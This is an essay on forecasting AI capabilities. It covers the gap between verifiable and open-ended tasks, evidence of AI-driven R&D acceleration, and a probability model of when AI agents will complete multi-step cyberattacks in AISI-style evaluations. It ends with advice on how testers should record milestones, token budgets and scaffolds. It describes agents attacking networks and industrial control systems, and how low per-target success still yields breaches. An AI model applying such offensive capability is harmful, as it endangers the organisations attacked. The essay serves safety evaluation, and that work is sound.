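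In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, where progress has been fastest. As evidence, they cite the papers that expert reviewers rejected.

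Two rejected papers, written at about the same time, can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. METR's November results also point to a gap, since its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. To find out whether the gap is growing, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do regularly.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quantifies a similar complaint by comparing projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on September 1, the projection was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that the estimate was about 12 minutes.

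Part of this gap may come from the projections, because Naam inferred the task lengths from a more general score of AI capability. METR's direct measurement for Mythos in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is still about 15 times as long as 12 minutes, although the models and companies aren't the same. Staff may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower its success rate at every length.

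Other evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. METR examined Anthropic's internal work in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

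This finding can be true even if agents can't do open-ended research. If AI takes over a share $f$ of the work and does it in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Automating half of the research work would double the pace, even if people still made every decision about direction. An agent that can't choose a good research question can still save a great deal of time for someone who can. Games have no comparable benefit from partial automation, since being able to make an iron pickaxe doesn't get an agent any diamonds if it never finds one.

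Attackers can fill gaps in the same way. AISI thinks that a person guiding the agent could have improved the Zero Energy results, but Zorz reports that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A forecast of when AI will complete the whole chain alone may therefore give a date well after AI has begun to increase the danger.

### A 12-step forecast

Suppose testers find that an AI system completes each step of a 12-step attack 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%. Halving the error rate three times raises success at each step to 90%, 95% and then 97.5%, which raises the chance of completing the attack to 28%, 54% and then 74%.

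A system with a 7% success rate has about an even chance of failing all ten test runs, while at 28% that chance is under 4%. One halving could easily take a system from no successes in ten runs to three, the respective results for Claude Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

A forecaster needs a rate of improvement to turn the halvings into dates. In Ord's proposed constant-hazard model, halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, so three halvings take as long as three doublings. Three doublings take about 20 months at the long-run pace on METR's software tasks, and about 13 months at the pace for models released since 2023.

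The forecast changes a lot if the steps aren't independent, if the agent can retry or if it lacks one skill.

| Assumption | Starting point | One halving | Two halvings | Three halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no retries | 7% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Half the targets easy, half hard | 39% | 48% | 62% | 76% |
| One independent retry at each step | 61% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| One step stuck at 2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

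In the second row, the system completes 98% of steps on easy targets and 62% on hard ones, for an average of 80%. Its failures are correlated because most of them fall on the hard targets. Its success rate on full attacks starts far above 7%, since it already completes most attacks on easy targets, and then rises more gradually. A forecaster who expected a sudden jump from near zero would recognize the capability too late.

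The retry in the third row has the opposite disadvantage for a forecaster. If the test allows retries but the real target doesn't, success looks closer than it is. Retries also help much less when the system fails for the same reason each time.

The last row is closest to the pattern in the argument's conclusion. Eleven steps improve steadily while one stays at 2%, so the system almost never finishes. If a new model then performs that step as well as the others, success jumps from 1.5% to 74%. Something similar could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and its successors had a perfect record, although the published results don't establish this.

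A forecaster can't tell from a time-horizon curve which of these explanations is right. Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a curve of the kind METR fits can also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate. Repeated runs on the same tasks give better evidence. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. The second row is therefore more realistic than the first.

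### What forecasters should record

Testers can find the hardest steps by recording what share of the runs that reach each milestone go on to pass it. A step stuck at 2% then stands out long before any run finishes. Few runs reach the last milestones, so testers could start extra runs from a saved state just before them, as Salimans and Chen did to train their agent on Montezuma's Revenge. They should report these runs separately, because an agent that starts late has no notes from the earlier steps.

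Tracking milestones doesn't guarantee a long warning before a model completes the whole task. AISI's other early range required a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's tests of models released up to February 2026, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack.

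Testers also need to repeat runs on several targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy were all on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks. If targets differ as much as METR's tasks do, ten runs on each of five networks would be more informative than 50 runs on one.

A score is hard to interpret without a record of how it was produced, including the interface, scaffold, tools, number of tokens, any human help and the exact version of the model. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the scaffold. A forecaster who compared its score on a weaker scaffold with a later model's score on a better one would see a large advance even if the models were equally capable.

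Failure on a small budget shows only that the budget was too small for that system. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the attack needed no special skill to raise it. In a separate set of tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time. Testers should therefore try several budgets, and if the score is still rising at the largest one, they should treat it as a minimum estimate of what the system can do.

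Forecasts should also give separate dates for first success and reliable success, because the two can be far apart even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on simple problems arranged in groups of four similar prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and similar prompts.

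The delay could last years on long tasks. Ord calculated that if time horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%. At METR's faster rate for recent models, the delay is a little over two years. Both figures are rough because they assume a constant failure rate.

The date that matters depends on the harm. A company that wants to leave an agent in charge of its experiments needs the agent to succeed reliably, while an attacker may need only one success. If a system succeeds in 7% of its attacks and tries ten companies with independent results, it has a 52% chance of getting into at least one of them.
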